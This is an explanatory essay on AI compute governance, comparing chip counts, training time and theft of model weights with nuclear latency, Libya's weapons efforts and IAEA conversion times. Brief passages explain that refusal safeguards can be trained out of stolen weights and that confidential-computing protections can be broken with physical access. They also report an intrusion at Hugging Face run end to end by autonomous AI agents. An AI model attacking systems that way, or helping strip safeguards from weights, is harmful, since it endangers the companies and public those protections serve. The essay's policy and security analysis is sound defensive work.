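# Obtaining finished AI model weights instead of training a model, and what this means for chip stocks as a measure of latency

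## Chips, training runs, weights and latency

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A government or company that wants such a file can train a model itself, which takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and months of computing. It can also get a copy of someone else's file through theft or a leak, or by downloading it if the developer has put it online. Researchers who design international agreements on AI tend to start from the case where a state trains its own model. They treat the number of advanced chips a state holds as a rough sign of how close it is to a dangerous AI capability, much as centrifuges and uranium are a sign of how close it is to a bomb. How good a sign this is depends on what the chips do in making a model and on what "close" means.

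### Training and inference

Training begins with a file of random weights. The chips run a passage of text through the model, which outputs a guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one). Software compares the guess with the actual next token, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the guess, and adjusts them all slightly. After this process has been repeated over trillions of tokens, the model can write code or answer a question about chemistry. Developers call this stage pre-training. More training follows, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, lists both stages among the work that went into the model, along with alignment, which means making a model behave as its makers intend.

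Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the arithmetic in a training run with the standard rule of thumb of six operations (additions or multiplications) per weight per token. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and took about 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train, which implies some 16 trillion tokens. At two bytes per weight, the finished file is about 810 gigabytes and would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

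Inference means running the finished model to get output from it, without changing the weights. Each token takes about a third of the computation it takes in training, because the chips don't have to calculate corrections to the weights. Users' conversations don't depend on one another, so an operator can run a single copy of the model on a few chips or thousands of copies on many. A training run, by contrast, is one job in which all the chips keep correcting the same set of weights and have to stay synchronized. Inference for a large number of users still takes a lot of computation. Rahman, citing earlier work, notes that the operations used for inference over a model's life are generally within a factor of ten of those used for training.

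### Latency and breakout time

"Latency" in this sense comes from the study of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan opened his chapter *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* by asking how quickly governments with different levels of expertise and technology could build a nuclear weapon if they chose to. Latency is the time from that decision to a finished weapon, so a state can be very close to a bomb without wanting one. Sagan asked, for example, how fast Tehran could make a weapon from its low-enriched uranium, and whether states could rearm in five days or would need five years if all of them had disarmed. He also complained that political scientists often ignored the technical facts of the fuel cycle, while the technical literature often left out the politics.

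Breakout time is the time an actor takes to acquire a forbidden capability after deciding to do so. It is a narrower idea than latency, which any actor has to some degree, because it applies only where a rule forbids the capability.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, extended the term to chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development, and they worry that a country might sign an agreement to halt it and then secretly break the agreement. They ask about "compute breakout time", the time an actor would need to carry out a given prohibited AI activity ("compute" means computing power). Their examples are mostly about hardware, such as how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip in the class of Nvidia's H100, or how long a state would take to build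 a covert data center. They also ask how governments could lengthen breakout time and suggest dismantling the chip supply chain as one way, but they leave open how long would be long enough.

Barnett and Scher look at chips first because advanced training needs many of them, large numbers are hard to hide, anyone can count them, and only a few firms make them. They add that this could change, since better algorithms may cut the number of chips that dangerous AI requires and more countries may learn to make their own. They also ask, more broadly, how long an actor would need to reach a particular level of model capability from different starting points, as Sagan did for nuclear weapons.

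### From chips to days

A chip count is a stock and latency is a time, so an inspector who wants to get from one to the other needs a conversion. For training it is simple:

> training interval = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

A training run of 5×10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips takes about 145 days if each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and the cluster achieves 40% of its peak. At that rate, the cluster performs 4×10¹⁹ useful operations per second and finishes in 1.25×10⁷ seconds. With 10,000 chips and everything else equal, the run takes ten times as long, 1,447 days or about four years.

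The operation count used here is probably a little behind current practice. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps large public databases on AI training, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at roughly 5×10²⁶ operations. But training runs are growing quickly. The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ was Grok-3, in February 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the number of operations used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, 5×10²⁶ would become 2.5×10²⁷ in one year.

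The number of chips in the worked example is about right. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra came out of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. But those chips were faster than the ones in the example. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type and mentions 400,000 more on the way. By Rahman's figures, a chip of that type (the GB200) peaks at about 2.25×10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, against 0.99×10¹⁵ for the older H100, so the example describes a cluster of H100s. On 100,000 GB200s, the same run would take 64 days, and a 145-day run could perform 1.1×10²⁷ operations.

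This is why a chip count alone is a poor measure of computing power, so Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. By that measure, the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of peak, the whole site would finish the example run in under ten days.

The 40% figure is an assumption. Chips lose time waiting for one another, and they break. Meta reported 419 hardware failures over 54 days while it trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, which Rahman calculates is about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every half hour. Still, 40% seems roughly right, since it gives 68 days for the whole Llama run, which is consistent with a 54-day failure log. Training could also be faster, because an H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and a developer that can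 train that way might halve the time.

A bigger problem with reading the result as a breakout time is that the formula covers only the final run. Before that run, a developer does many experiments to find out what to train and how, and these can use more computing than the run itself. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less computing than GPT-4.5 in the final run but probably more once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The formula also assumes that the chips are already in a working data center. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. For an actor with 100,000 H100s, 145 days is therefore close to the minimum time from the decision to train to a finished model, and an actor that starts without a training recipe or a data center will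 need much longer.

### Why a longer run does not make up for fewer chips

Under the formula, an actor with 10,000 chips could start a four-year run today, but it would finish about two years sooner if it waited a year before starting. At the growth rates that Rahman uses for today's unregulated industry, the same money would then buy 1.37 times as much computing power, and better methods would get the same result from a third of the operations. Together these would shorten the run by a factor of about four, to a little under a year.

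Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this observation into a general limit. Imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline *T* who has to choose a starting date *S*. Computing power per dollar grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so the hardware available at the start is proportional to e^(*gS*), and the run then lasts for *T* − *S*. The total work done by the deadline is proportional to the product:

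> e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

Starting later increases the first factor and decreases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best run lasts 1/*g*. Anyone who trains for longer would have done better to start later.

With hardware progress alone, at the 2022 estimate of *g* = 0.281 per year, the limit is about three and a half years. Better algorithms and growing budgets shorten it because their rates add to *g*. Including algorithms lowers the limit to 1.2 years, and including both lowers it to 6.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues thought the algorithm rate was the least reliable part of the calculation because it came from computer vision, and they suspected that language models were improving faster.

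Rahman reruns the calculation with newer rates, writing the longest sensible run as *T* = 1/(*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I), where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware, software and investment. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of pre-training methods threefold, and spending on frontier training 3.5-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures (0.31, 1.10 and 1.25) sum to 2.67, so *T* is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months.

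Rahman's main analysis uses a very different figure, 740 days. It assumes that a treaty restricts AI development and that progress has slowed to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment. Those rates are guesses about how well such a treaty would work, based on correspondence with the people who drafted one proposal. The more a treaty slows progress, the longer a training run can usefully last, so a violator needs fewer chips. But Rahman adds that a longer run also gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time to expose it.

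Epoch AI has since updated its own limit to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. This is longer than Rahman's 4.5 months mostly because Epoch leaves out budget growth, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips mid-run and so gains little by waiting for more money. That seems right for a large company. Actual training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach the limit around 2027.

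None of these cases quite fits a state that cannot import chips at all. It has no better hardware to wait for and no use for a bigger budget, so only the software term is left, provided that new methods still reach it. The formula then gives about 11 months. Each limit implies a smallest useful chip stock for the example run:

| What improves while the actor waits | Longest useful run | H100s for 5×10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak |
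|---|---|---|
| Hardware, methods and budgets, at current rates (Rahman) | 4.5 months | about 106,000 |
| Hardware and methods, at current rates (Epoch AI) | 8.6 months | about 55,000 |
| Methods only, at current rates | 11 months | about 44,000 |
| All three, at the slower treaty rates (Rahman) | 740 days | about 20,000 |

These limits are on what makes sense, and they are not physically impossible to exceed. The model behind them assumes smooth progress and a developer that buys its chips. A developer that rents chips has even more reason to wait and then train briefly on a great many. An actor that wanted one particular capability, and did not care what its rivals had by then, could still train for four years, though that would be a slow way to get it. If it did care about its rivals, it would end up hopelessly behind, because four more years of fivefold annual growth would make frontier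 runs about 600 times larger than the one it had just finished.

The formula estimates only training time, so an inspector who has counted a state's chips can judge how far it is from a frontier model only if the state has to train one itself. A holder of 10,000 H100s falls short in every row of the table, but it could still get a frontier model by obtaining the weights. Training on 100,000 chips for 145 days produces a file of weights, and Barnett and Scher warn that the theft of such files would greatly add to the risk of proliferation.

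## Buying a bomb compared with enriching uranium

The nearest nuclear equivalent to obtaining finished weights would be buying a finished bomb. The buyer would skip producing the explosive material, which is the slowest part of making a bomb. Natural uranium is unsuitable because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and weapons typically use uranium with about 90%. A state can raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges (enrichment), or it can irradiate uranium in a reactor and chemically separate the plutonium that forms (reprocessing). Both take specialised plants and usually years of work. Libya seems to have first asked other governments to sell it a bomb, and it later bought equipment to make its own.

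### Libya's attempts to buy a bomb

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in a coup in 1969. The next year, his deputy, Major Jalloud, went to Beijing and asked Premier Zhou Enlai to sell him an atomic bomb, according to *Anatomy of a Dialogue with Libya* (1978), a Federation of American Scientists report on a conference in Tripoli. Zhou politely refused. Jalloud later tried to get missile and nuclear technology as part of a deal in which Libya would recognise the government in Beijing.

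Later writers have repeated the story with varying confidence. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons* states it as fact without citing a source. *Libya Nuclear Overview*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds "reportedly". FAS itself credited the story to journalists, and none of the three cites a Chinese or Libyan document. The story is plausible, but none of these accounts offers public proof of it.

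The evidence for India is weaker. NTI writes that Libyan agents "allegedly" tried to buy nuclear weapons there in 1978, but its only source is a report from 1992. Firstpost's *India refused to sell nuke tech despite offers* (2012) relays an Indian defence journal's account that India turned down "huge" sums from Libya, Iran and Iraq, but that account places the offers in the 1980s and says they were for nuclear technology. It may be a garbled version of the 1978 story or describe a separate approach. By 1978 India had exploded only one device, in 1974, and probably had no finished weapon to sell. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011) warns that public sources on secret weapons programmes often conflict and that its compilers could not check many of the claims.

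The evidence that Libya wanted nuclear weapons is clearer than the evidence that it tried to buy them. In November 1978 the director of FAS asked Ahmed El-Shahati, who ran the foreign liaison office of Libya's People's General Congress, whether the country was seeking nuclear weapons, and El-Shahati confirmed that it was. Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) three years earlier and promised not to acquire any.

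### What the Khan network sold

The evidence for what Libya bought later is far better, because Libya opened its sites to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at the end of 2003. The IAEA checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes what the inspectors found.

The main seller was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had stolen centrifuge designs from the European consortium URENCO in the 1970s and used them to start Pakistan's weapons programme. He later sold the technology abroad through middlemen, who placed orders with workshops and suppliers in thirteen countries. Khan first offered it to a senior Libyan official in January 1984. Libya declined because the official thought the country lacked the scientific and industrial capacity to use it. Between 1989 and 1991, Libya bought information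 on an early centrifuge, the L-1, and felt it had overpaid.

Libya returned to the network in 1995 and in 1997 received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. By October 2000 it had one running successfully. It then ordered 5,000 of the more advanced L-2 centrifuges and later raised the order to 10,000. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they did not include rotors, without which a centrifuge cannot spin. Libya also received about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. NTI describes this amount as enough for one weapon. In 2004 the Arms Control Association reported that the gas's origin was still unsettled, with one police report pointing to Pakistan and uncorroborated information pointing to North Korea.

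In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. According to NTI, American intelligence analysts believed the documents described a bomb that China had tested in the late 1960s and allegedly shared with Pakistan. If that is right, and if Jalloud did go to Beijing, Libya ended up with drawings for roughly the kind of weapon it had asked for thirty years before. Libya told the inspectors that it had nobody competent to evaluate the documents.

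The IAEA calls a state's account "consistent" with its findings when it has enough information to confirm the account, and "not inconsistent" when nothing contradicts it but too little evidence survives to confirm it. It judged Libya's account of the L-2 order "consistent", since inspectors had equipment, environmental samples, interviews with members of the network, and payment and shipping records. It judged Libya's account of the whole programme "not inconsistent". That account includes Libya's statement that it never went on to design a weapon, and inspectors found no sign that it had.

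Libyan envoys approached Britain and the United States in March 2003 about giving up the programme. In October the two countries intercepted a German ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Gaddafi announced that he would disclose and dismantle all of Libya's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. At that point Libya had no complete set of linked centrifuges and had produced no enriched uranium. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture weapon components.

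The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, blames the weakness of the Libyan state for how little the programme achieved with so much money. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s and could not train enough scientists, and those he had often did not turn up for work. Staff left some equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. The head of the programme and one of Gaddafi's sons told her they had been five years from the nuclear threshold, an estimate she calls clearly unrealistic in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*.

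Libya could buy the equipment but could not make it work. A finished bomb would have required much less of Libyan engineers, but nobody would sell one.

### Counting plants

Political scientists usually measure nuclear latency by what a state has built. In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach introduced a dataset of the enrichment and reprocessing plants that states operated between 1939 and 2012, from laboratory scale upwards. A state with at least one such plant counts as having some latency. By this measure, 31 countries have had the capacity to make bombs, and only ten of them did so.

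Counting plants is sensible because making fissile material is usually the bottleneck, but the method assumes that a state has to make its own. Libya's score in 1970 would have stayed at zero even if Jalloud had bought a bomb in Beijing.

The assumption has been safe in practice, as no government is known to have sold a finished nuclear weapon. One reason is the NPT. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II forbids the other parties to receive them. But the treaty can't explain why China and India reportedly refused Libya, since China did not join until 1992 and India never has.

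Self-interest is probably the better explanation. Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1970 and nine have them today, so a buyer has few possible sellers. A government that sells a bomb reduces its own arsenal and risks having the bomb used against it. If the buyer uses it, investigators may be able to trace the material back to the seller. A buyer could offer little that would make up for the lost weapon and these risks, and even Gaddafi, who had oil money, apparently could not offer enough.

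### The warheads left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

Three states acquired finished nuclear weapons without making them. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range warheads in Ukraine, some 1,400 in Kazakhstan and a much smaller number in Belarus, as well as thousands of shorter-range weapons. None of the three had an enrichment or reprocessing plant. A count of such plants would have been zero for Ukraine, even though the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was on its territory.

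But Ukraine could not have fired the missiles, because Moscow kept the launch codes and the command system. At first, Kyiv could realistically hope only to block a launch. Analysts at the time thought Ukraine might need 12 to 18 months to gain full control. It had a large missile factory and many experienced engineers, which put it in a better position than most countries would have been, but it had no plant for making or refurbishing warheads, which need regular maintenance. The shorter-range weapons were back in Russia by May 1992. The long-range warheads followed by the end of 1996, after negotiations that brought Ukraine money, reactor fuel and security assurances.

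In this case, a measure based on plants completely missed the arrival of the weapons. It was still a fair guide to which states could use and maintain an arsenal, but only because Moscow had kept the codes. If the warheads had been unlocked and ready to fire, there would have been three new nuclear powers within days.

The codes also would not have been an obstacle forever, because a state that has a warhead can in principle take it apart, remove the plutonium or uranium and build a new weapon with it. How long that takes depends on what else the state has, and nuclear inspectors have a table that covers part of that time.

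### Conversion times

The IAEA defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the finished metal components of a bomb. The closer the material already is to that form, the shorter the time. The last column gives the detection goals, which are how quickly inspectors aim to notice missing material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes these goals from an older edition of the IAEA's glossary.

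| What the state starts with | What it still has to do | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | Cast and machine the parts | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, such as oxides | Turn the compound into metal, then as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Reprocess the fuel, then as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
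| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | Enrich it (or irradiate it and reprocess), then as above | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These figures generously assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes (with dummy parts made from substitute metals, for instance), and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the weapon.

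Cochran, a physicist who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, checked the 7–10 days in the first row against the making of Little Boy, the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945. Its uranium came in small batches from Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which by his estimate had not made enough for the whole bomb until about 14 July. The last finished uranium parts were flown out of Albuquerque on the morning of 26 July. He concludes that Los Alamos made those parts in nine days or less, allowing two days for the metal to get there from Oak Ridge. The laboratory had built and tested the rest of the bomb in advance, as the IAEA's assumptions require. The check depends on a reconstructed production record and covers only the last few parts, but a modern bomb of the type the IAEA assumes would need only one or two uranium parts, so 7–10 days looks reasonable.

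He was less happy with other parts of the table. He thought three weeks was too long for compounds, because a small laboratory could turn enough plutonium for several bombs into metal in a few days. A state with a working reprocessing plant could also secretly divert separated plutonium, which would move it from the third row to the second. He found the one-month detection goal puzzling, since a state that started with metal could finish its components weeks before an inspector noticed anything. He said even 7–10 days would be too short for the IAEA's staff to write a report to its board.

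The assumption that all the plants exist matters because a state without a reprocessing plant would spend nearly all of the time building one. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a state could have a "quick and dirty" plant running four to six months after starting construction and would get its first 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week later.

Libya is an even clearer example. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, and the IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as enough that a bomb can't be ruled out. The last row of the table would put Libya 3–12 months from bomb components, but it had spent two decades failing to enrich any uranium. Conversion times are therefore close to a minimum for a well-prepared state. They are meant to help inspectors decide how often to visit, not to serve as forecasts.

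Conversion times depend on what a state holds as well as what it can make. If two states have identical plants, but one has bomb-grade metal and the other has reactor fuel, their times differ by months. The table goes no further than metal. The IAEA also analyses "acquisition paths", the routes by which a state could get a bomb, and defines each as ending in one bomb's worth of material in metallic form. Neither covers a state that bought a finished weapon, whose conversion time would be zero.

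An AI version of the table would need rows for model weights as well as chips. A state with 100,000 H100s and a training recipe but no weights would be in the 145-day row. A state with a weaker model's weights might have a head start, much as a state with low-enriched uranium has a head start on making bomb-grade material. A state with the finished weights would have no training left to do, however few chips it owned. Inspectors can leave finished weapons out of the nuclear table because nobody sells them. Whether they could leave finished weights out of the AI table depends on how similar a file of weights is to a bomb.

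### How a file of weights differs from a bomb

Unlike a bomb, a model's weights can be copied. Making a second bomb takes as much uranium as the first, while a second copy of Llama 3.1-405B takes another 810 gigabytes of disk space. A state that obtained a bomb could use it only once, but if it obtained the weights, it could run them on every suitable chip it owned and give copies to its allies while keeping its own.

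Copying also changes what the seller gives up. A sale to Libya would have left China with one bomb fewer, but a company or spy who sells a copy of some weights still has them. The seller loses only exclusivity, which may be worth billions of dollars to the developer but is worth nothing to a thief. The buyer can then sell copies too, so the number of possible suppliers tends to grow with every transfer, whereas the number of governments that could sell a bomb has stayed in single digits.

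Theft of model weights is also harder to notice than theft of nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors compare how much material a plant should have with how much they measure, and a gap may mean that someone has taken some. Even so, Cochran points out that measurement error alone can leave 4 to 8 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for at a small reprocessing plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Copying a file, however, leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The owner can only find out from traces of the copying, such as unusual network traffic, or from the copy turning up somewhere else.

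Meta put the Llama weights online for anyone to download, and other developers do the same with their models. No government has done anything similar with a bomb. Article I of the NPT works partly because the states it binds mostly want to keep their weapons to themselves, but a rule against transferring weights would have to restrain developers who see publishing them as good business or good science.

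The weapon designs held by the Khan network resemble AI model weights in that they can be copied without limit. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. It called this a matter of serious concern, and it could not be sure that it had found every copy. The designs still did Libya little good, because it had neither the material nor the people to build a weapon from them. Weapons can therefore stay scarce even after their designs leak. A finished AI model is itself a file, so it can leak the way a weapon design can.

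Model weights also have disadvantages compared with a stolen warhead. The warhead comes with everything it needs to explode except the codes, while someone who obtains weights still needs chips to run the model. Weights don't decay as warheads do, but they become outdated as developers release better models, and a holder who can't train models can catch up only by acquiring newer weights.

### Is there a lock for weights?

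Engineers have spent decades making sure that possessing a warhead is not enough to use it. The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, in the 1960s, largely because it kept many of the weapons at allied bases in Europe. The locks sit deep inside the weapon, and modern versions disable it after too many wrong codes. They also let a host country have American bombs on its soil without controlling them, a distinction Article I also makes.

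The safeguards that developers train into a model, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, are a bit like the code lock on a nuclear warhead. But the refusal is stored in the same weights as everything else, so anyone who has the file can train the model further until it stops refusing, as if the warhead came with the tools for resetting its code.

Encryption is a much closer match to the locks on the Soviet warheads in Ukraine. A thief who copies an encrypted file can't use it without the key, which can be kept somewhere else, as the Soviet codes were kept in Moscow. But chips have to do arithmetic on the unencrypted weights, so there is normally an unencrypted copy in memory wherever the model is running, and a thief with access to the running system can go after that copy. One unencrypted copy is enough, because the thief can make as many more as they like. An engineer in Ukraine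 who defeated the lock on one warhead would have had one usable warhead and about 1,900 still to unlock.

Some chips, including the H100, have a mode designed to close this gap. The hardware decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, so a developer could run a model in a foreign data center without handing over the weights. This is roughly the position Ukraine was in, with the weapon in one country and control of it in another, and it is vulnerable in the same way. Researchers have broken several protections of this kind after getting physical access to the machine, and a government that has seized a data center has full physical access and plenty of time.

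The lock also has to be in place before the file gets out, just as Moscow already held the codes when it lost the territory. A developer that has published its weights, or lost an unencrypted copy, cannot add a lock afterwards.

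## Theft of model weights

Theft of weights means that one actor secretly obtains a copy of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights and sells or limits access. A leak puts the file where anyone can download it. Both can begin with the same break-in, but a leak is public, so an inspector can revise the estimate for every state at once. After a theft, one state is much closer to having a frontier model, and the inspector may have no reason to revise any estimate.

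Theft also takes different resources from training, and a state with very few chips can still have very good hackers. North Korea, for example, would struggle to assemble 100,000 H100s, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites allegations that the country spends 10–20% of its military budget, or around $400–800 million, on cyber operations.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Companies and governments got most of the vocabulary they now use for this subject from a report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. The methods range from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee or storming the building. A few go through the model itself, for instance by training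 another model on its outputs, which gives the attacker only an imitation.

The report sorts attackers into five grades by the money, people, skill and existing access behind an operation, and defines a security level (SL) to match each grade.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
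| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that decrypt weights only in a protected area; four layers |
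| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods to be infeasible for the first three grades of attacker but feasible for states. A company could therefore be well defended against criminals without ever having considered these eight.

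The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, is turning the top level into a detailed standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), compares a top-priority state operation to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion. That maximum is several times the training costs that RAND gives for GPT-4 ($78 million) and Google's Gemini Ultra (nearly $200 million). But a state that can't get the chips can't train a model at any price. RAND also notes that for a government with a standing hacking service, one more operation costs much less than the full amount, because the government has already paid for the tools.

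Meeting a security level doesn't guarantee that a lab will stop the attacks that level is meant to stop. RAND defines SL4 as "likely" to stop a standard state operation, and says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. Attackers can also try again. If a lab has a 90% chance of stopping each operation and faces ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent. RAND thinks the leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, although these would be spread across all their targets.

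The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. RAND took roughly the middle of these views, so its table is more reliable about attacks by criminals than by states.

### Where the labs stand

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. Some of the hardware did not exist, and RAND thought labs would probably need help from the national security community. The Task Force's draft of March 2026 treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on the parts that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, so that a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Current chips still do not meet SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the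 protected area for weights depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not design such protections to withstand physical attacks.

It is harder to find out which level below SL5 the labs have reached, because they don't publish it. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that perhaps a few advanced ones were starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, but Thiergart works with security engineers from the labs and is better placed to make one than most people.

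The labs' safety frameworks are of limited help in judging how well model weights are protected. These policies describe how a company will manage catastrophic risks, including the theft of its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They cover all of risk management, so a low score doesn't show that a company's weights are easy to steal. But the paper also found that companies often promise to develop a protection later, or to act "as appropriate", and outsiders can't check such promises.

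Anthropic's 2025 framework was more specific than most. The company promised to protect its strongest models at the time from criminal groups, corporate spies and most other thieves, but not from governments that target the company specifically. This is roughly SL3 in RAND's terms.

Experts do not seem to think the labs can close the gap alone. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs most. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, protected computing for weights came fourth, and tamper-proof hardware modules to hold the weights came eighth. RAND had recommended both technologies two years earlier. Some of the people behind the ranking work for companies that sell AI security, so they have a reason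 to find it lacking, but the top priority is a job for governments and would not bring those companies much business.

If Thiergart's estimate is still about right, a leading lab can probably keep out most criminals, but probably not a capable intelligence service that keeps trying.

### The record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the science that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They added that security varies between developers.

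In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells access to models that write stories and draw anime-style pictures, announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. Files from the break-in, including the weights of its image model, soon circulated on file-sharing networks. NovelAI had not published those weights, so this looks like a theft, though it became a leak within days.

The two accounts may still be compatible. NovelAI's announcement mentioned software and source code but did not confirm the loss of weights. The Safety Report also deals with general-purpose AI, while NovelAI's model only generated images. It was an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download. The break-in shows that hackers can take weights from a small company, but it is poor evidence about labs with large security teams.

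The nearest thing to a theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies and was hacked twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated criminal group carried out the first breach. In the second, the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company said the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

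So criminals do seem to have reached some model weights, but these were for unfinished models belonging to a hosting company's customers. Nothing public connects the models to a frontier lab. The criminals were probably after access tokens rather than weights, as 杨 writes. A token lets its holder use a model at the owner's expense, and tokens sell on the black market. Greig cites Google researchers who saw such hijackings run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. A hijacker can use even a closed model this way, but only until the owner notices the bill and cancels the token, whereas the owner can't disable stolen weights.

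Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, also had an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents ran from start to finish. The attack reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. This was not a theft of closed weights either, but RAND had warned that its 2024 scores for what each grade of attacker could do might change. If AI agents can do the work of a skilled team, attackers with modest resources may be able to run operations that used to take a much larger organisation.

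The record is less reassuring about governments than about criminals. Criminals usually want to sell what they steal or show it off, so their thefts tend to become public, as the theft from NovelAI did. A government that stole a frontier model would want to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years.

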